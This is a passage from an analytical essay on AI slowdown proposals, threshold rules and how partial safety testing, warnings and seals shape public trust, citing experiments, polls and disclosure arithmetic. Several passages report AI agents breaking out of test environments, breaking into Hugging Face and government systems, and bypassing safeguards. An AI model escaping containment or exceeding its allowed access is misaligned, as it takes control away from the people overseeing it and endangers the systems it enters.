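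The same disagreement arises over competition between countries. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage (Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). This is plausible while the United States has a comfortable lead. A six-week delay uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead, so a company or country can't delay many times unless its rivals slow down too.

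Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and making American models harder to steal or copy. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely. His plan may make one even less likely. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give China a reason to refuse one. Neither country could yet verify that the other had slowed down.

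People who want much stronger restraint may also doubt the motives of those proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown designed by the leading company could protect its position, which is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, though not a reason to reject the slowdown.

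### Conditions that both sides could accept

People who fear a catastrophe and people who fear needless regulation could both accept a rule that imposes little burden until a stated danger appears. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes such rules. If a model has a dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer must delay development or release until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, customers must have no easy way to get that help. Two people can agree on this rule even if one expects the ability next year and the other thinks it will never appear.

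The more worried side would need the rule to take effect well below the dangerous level, since tests can miss abilities. It would also need somebody outside the company to be able to enforce the rule, and the rule to stay in force whatever competitors do. The more sceptical side would want the rule to apply to every company with similarly capable models, so that it doesn't punish the careful ones, and the restrictions to end once a developer has shown that its safeguards work. It would also want regular reviews in case the danger has been exaggerated.

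Recent proposals from the two leading companies contain some of these conditions. According to La Nación, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models above certain levels of ability if the safeguards don't match those levels. He also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. To pass the first, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model reliably. OpenAI would relax the limits as confidence in safety methods grew.

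The proposal would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until governments or companies settle that, OpenAI would measure whether it had reached a threshold and decide whether to stop.

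## What does partial coverage do to public trust?

Most people can't check a company's safety measurements themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever reports them. Partial coverage makes that decision harder. People may trust systems that nobody has tested, or distrust a company because it admitted what it left out.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness is how far that reliance is justified. A company that quietly repairs a dangerous flaw becomes more trustworthy but gains no trust, because nobody knows about the repair. Adding a "safety tested" badge to an unchanged product may increase trust in the company even though the product is no safer.

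Trust is most useful when it matches how safe a system is. Suppose one AI assistant makes a serious mistake in 1 answer out of 1,000 and another in 1 out of 50. An accountant who knows this can use the first for routine work and check everything the second produces. If both have the same safety badge, she may check too little of the second assistant's work. A campaign that raised trust in both would make this worse.

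British MPs have nevertheless recommended a strategy that would "maximise public trust" and so speed up the adoption of AI, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee also wants much stronger safeguards. But a government that judged its success by surveys of trust could improve its results through publicity, and an accurate warning that lowered trust would count as a failure.

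### What people infer from a missing warning

Warnings on some items can change what people think of the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw six of the false headlines labeled as disputed by fact-checkers.

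On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored an average of 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. In the group that saw warnings, labelled false headlines scored 0.187 and unlabelled ones 0.229. True headlines, which were never labelled, also scored higher in that group, at 0.542 compared with 0.530. These effects are small, but the gain for unlabelled headlines was about a third as large as the loss for labelled ones. When the researchers asked some people in the warning group what a missing label meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

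The second experiment involved 1,568 people who were willing to share political content on social media, and it used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red. Without any labels, participants would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped, that share fell to 16.1% for the stamped headlines but rose to 36.2% for the unstamped false ones.

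The labels still did more good than harm. Participants would have considered sharing about 21% of all the false headlines, labelled and unlabelled. But if both effects stayed the same size, labelling fewer than about 32% of the false headlines would make people share more of them overall. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the second effect should shrink if readers know that fact-checkers have looked at very little.

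The participants' inference was partly correct. Half of the 32 headlines each person saw were true. Once 12 of the 16 false ones had a stamp, 16 of the remaining 20 were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true instead of 50%. But the four unstamped false headlines also gained credibility.

The researchers had also told participants in advance that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and that a headline without a label might be true or unchecked. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) highlights this in its review of earlier work because it means that explaining the policy does not remove the effect.

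Labelling the true headlines did remove the effect. In a third group, three-quarters of the true headlines had a "TRUE" stamp, so a missing stamp could only mean that nobody had checked. This group was slightly less willing to share unlabelled headlines than people who saw no labels.

A regulator that publishes only its warnings about AI models could cause the same problem. Suppose 10 of 50 models are dangerous, and the regulator tests five at random with a test that always reveals the danger. If it finds one dangerous model, as it would on average, and warns the public, nine of the other 49 are still dangerous, or 18%, compared with 20% before. A customer who knows the regulator tested only five models should barely change her mind about the rest, but one who assumes it tested all 50 will think the other 49 are safe.

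### Labels on AI-generated content

Recent experiments on AI labels provide less direct evidence. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than a panel of volunteers. Half of them read an article labelled as AI-generated, and the other half read it without the label. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. Since each person saw only one version, the experiment can't show whether labelling some articles makes people more confident in the unlabelled ones.

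Testing that would require a mixture of content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) criticises an earlier experiment for using only misleading AI-generated images, which meant it could not show how labels affect harmless posts with AI images or false posts with genuine photographs. A false post with a genuine photograph is like the unlabelled false headline, because it has no AI label and may gain credibility from that.

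In an older study of Airbnb hosts, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical profiles, all written by humans, and described them as written either by AI or by a person. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence*, the AI description lowered trust only when people believed the set contained both kinds. So a label can matter more when only some items have it. But this finding is about distrust of items described as AI-written, whereas the implied truth effect is extra trust in items without a warning.

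The British experiment and the Airbnb study therefore neither replicate the implied truth effect nor count against it. An AI label also differs from a fact-check because it describes how the content was made, not whether it is true. A safety test is more like a fact-check because both are supposed to provide evidence about quality. So the headline experiments are probably the better guide to how people would react to a list of tested models.

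### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A seal of approval marks the items that passed instead of the ones that failed. It can still mislead people if its requirements are easy to meet and the companies that most need a good reputation are the keenest to apply. Economists call this adverse selection.

The economist Benjamin Edelman found signs of it among websites in the 2000s. TRUSTe was the best-known organisation awarding online seals of trust. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular sites against safety ratings from the service SiteAdvisor. By those ratings, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained after he allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type.

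TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that its process was rigorous, that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal, and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These claims are compatible with Edelman's finding. Suppose 1,000 sites apply, 100 of them untrustworthy, and the certifier rejects half of those 100 and certifies everyone else. Of the 950 certified sites, 50 are untrustworthy, so the process has cut the rate from 10% among applicants to 5.3% among certified sites. But if the rate among sites in general is 2.5%, a site with a seal is still about twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a typical site.

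The comparison calls for some caution, partly because Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's standards also concerned privacy, and a site can handle personal information as promised but be untrustworthy in other ways. However, a shopper who sees a seal of trust is unlikely to know how narrow its scope is, so this distinction doesn't help her much.

Stricter requirements can reduce adverse selection by making a seal harder for bad applicants to get. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* contrasts TRUSTe with a rival scheme, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements.

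Voluntary testing of AI models doesn't obviously attract the worst companies at present. The American government's testing centre has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which probably joined for reasons other than a bad reputation. The worst companies would be more likely to volunteer if a government badge became a selling point and a developer could earn it with a few easy tests. A developer could also submit its safest model and let customers assume the result applied to its others.

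People may also read more into a government review than it contains. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering giving officials early access to new models, without necessarily giving them the power to block a release. Hatheway argued that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that the testing centre isn't independent enough because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. If officials couldn't block a release, a model could reach the market even after they had found serious problems. It could truthfully be described as reviewed by the government, but many customers would probably take that to mean the government had approved it.

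Hatheway thinks independent evaluation would build confidence, and cites a global survey by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey shows that wariness is common, but not that independent tests would reduce it. If the tests found serious problems, they should make people more wary.

### What Americans say about AI companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

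In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% of respondents similarly worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describes a third poll, from AP-NORC, which asked about the speed of development.

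| Question for American adults | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none 45% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Is it more important to develop AI safely or to stay ahead of other countries? | Safely 73%, stay ahead 23% | The Straits Times |
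| How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64% | Bull |

The 86% is strong evidence that people want compulsory standards, especially since the question mentions a cost. But the question doesn't specify which models or hazards the standards would cover. Someone who supports "independent safety standards" may imagine a test of every product, and might be disappointed by a law that applied to only five companies.

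Support for stopping AI also depends on what the poll asks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults conducted from 16 to 18 September, reports that very few people want AI stopped completely. These results can both be right, because temporarily halting powerful systems is much less drastic than ending AI.

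The polls are weaker evidence about trust in regulators. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and CBS News found that people wanted companies and the government to share responsibility. But people may want the government involved without fully trusting it to do the job well, because they trust companies even less.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 reduce trust?

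The clearest survey evidence of a loss of trust would come from asking the same question before and after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. A repeated Reuters/Ipsos question comes close. It asks whether AI is having a negative impact on society, and the share saying so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. But both of those polls came after the break-in, and the rise could be chance. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points for the September poll, and if the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 4 points.

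Quinnipiac's comparison covers a longer period, from March to September. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little, and was 53% in September. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own community rose from 65% to 72%, which is probably more than chance. But the increase may have more to do with electricity prices than with escaped AI agents.

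Even a clear change in September would be hard to attribute to the break-in. By then an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about human extinction, and leading companies had called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of those calls. The Quinnipiac respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), although the summer's best-known incidents involved agents.

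In Britain, the committee's November report asserts that "recent incidents have damaged that trust". Its summary supports this with a list of AI agents that broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards. Those incidents are good evidence that the systems were less trustworthy than people had assumed, but they don't show how much the public trusted them before or afterwards.

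The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had said in September that public concern had "multiplied" over the previous week, but LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* gives no figures. In October the committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Their testimony shows that some people with inside knowledge lost confidence in their employers, but former employees who object strongly enough to testify don't represent the British public. The claim may well be true, but confirming it would require a British survey that asked the same question before and after the summer.

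### Should developers publish the gaps?

A company that lists the gaps in its safeguards may lose customers to a rival that says nothing. But it should lose less trust if something later goes wrong in one of those gaps, because it never claimed to cover them.

Suppose 70% of customers trust a company that keeps quiet about its gaps, and 60% trust one that publishes them. After a failure, trust falls to 30% for the quiet company and 50% for the open one. If the chance of a failure is p, the average levels of trust are:

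quiet company: 70 − 40p

open company: 60 − 10p

The open company does better when p is above one-third. If its managers think a failure is much less likely than that, or expect to change jobs before one happens, they have a commercial reason to keep quiet. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why disclosure may have to be compulsory even if it would eventually benefit honest companies.

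The calculation also treats all trust as equally good. The quiet company's extra 10 percentage points come from customers who might have acted differently if they had known about the gaps. For example, a hospital might have kept a nurse to check the AI's advice. Those customers are worse off even if nothing goes wrong, because they are taking a risk they didn't choose.

Disclosing exactly where a filter fails would help people who want to get past it. The company can usually reduce this danger by publicly naming the hazard, model or site that a safeguard doesn't cover, and giving the technical details only to a regulator or an outside evaluator. People may also resent a precaution once they know it is partial, as the families of the Southall victims resented TPWS, but that isn't a good reason to hide its limits.

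Critics use the word "safetywashing" when a company makes itself or its products look safer than the evidence supports, by analogy with "greenwashing" in environmental advertising. The claims involved may all be true. For example, a developer may truthfully announce that it has passed 200 safety tests, but if all 200 concern offensive language, they provide no evidence about cyberattacks. The charge can be unfair, because any partial measure leaves something out, and a developer that describes the limits clearly isn't misleading anyone. A reasonable test is whether ordinary readers believe the measure covers more than it does, which a survey could check.

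In the headline experiments, Pennycook and colleagues found that a general explanation at the start wasn't enough, but marking each headline that had passed its check was. This suggests how a regulator could describe the limits of testing. It could publish a list of all the leading models and mark each one as "tested, serious problem found", "tested, no serious problem found" or "not tested". It could also add the date, the version and the hazards tested, so that a good result on biological weapons wouldn't reassure people about hacking.

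The remedy may work less well for AI than for news. Fact-checkers can often establish that a story is true, but a clean test result doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the testers didn't try. Customers might still treat "no serious problem found" as a "TRUE" stamp. The regulator would also have to watch for undue distrust of untested models, since people in the headline experiment became slightly too suspicious of unchecked items. A small developer could lose customers just because the regulator had no money to test its model. Such a developer should at least be able to ask for a test or publish results from an independent evaluator.

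A list of tests also doesn't show who decided that the results were good enough. Developers set their own safety thresholds, so two models could both "pass" even if one developer's standard was much lower than the other's. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the British committee concluded that the public is entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who acts when a developer breaches them.

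### How to test this directly

The evidence on warnings, labels and seals comes from studies of news, online content and websites. The participants never had to judge an untested AI model after learning that a regulator had tested some of its rivals. AI customers may react differently from people reading headlines. A company choosing an AI assistant for its accounts, for example, has more time to decide and more money at stake, and may ask the developer for the test results.

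A simple experiment could directly test whether warnings about some models make people trust untested ones more. Researchers could show people ten AI assistants and randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first group would see no safety information, the second would see warnings about the models that had failed a test, and the third would see the status of all ten, including the untested ones. If the second group trusted the untested models more than the first group did, warnings alone would have created false confidence. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether a complete list prevented it.

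If the effect were as large as in the second headline experiment, a rise from about 30% to 36%, and each person judged one untested model, each group would need roughly 850 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers should also give participants a task with mistakes planted in the assistant's answers and count how many answers they check, because people who say they distrust an AI system may still accept its work without looking.
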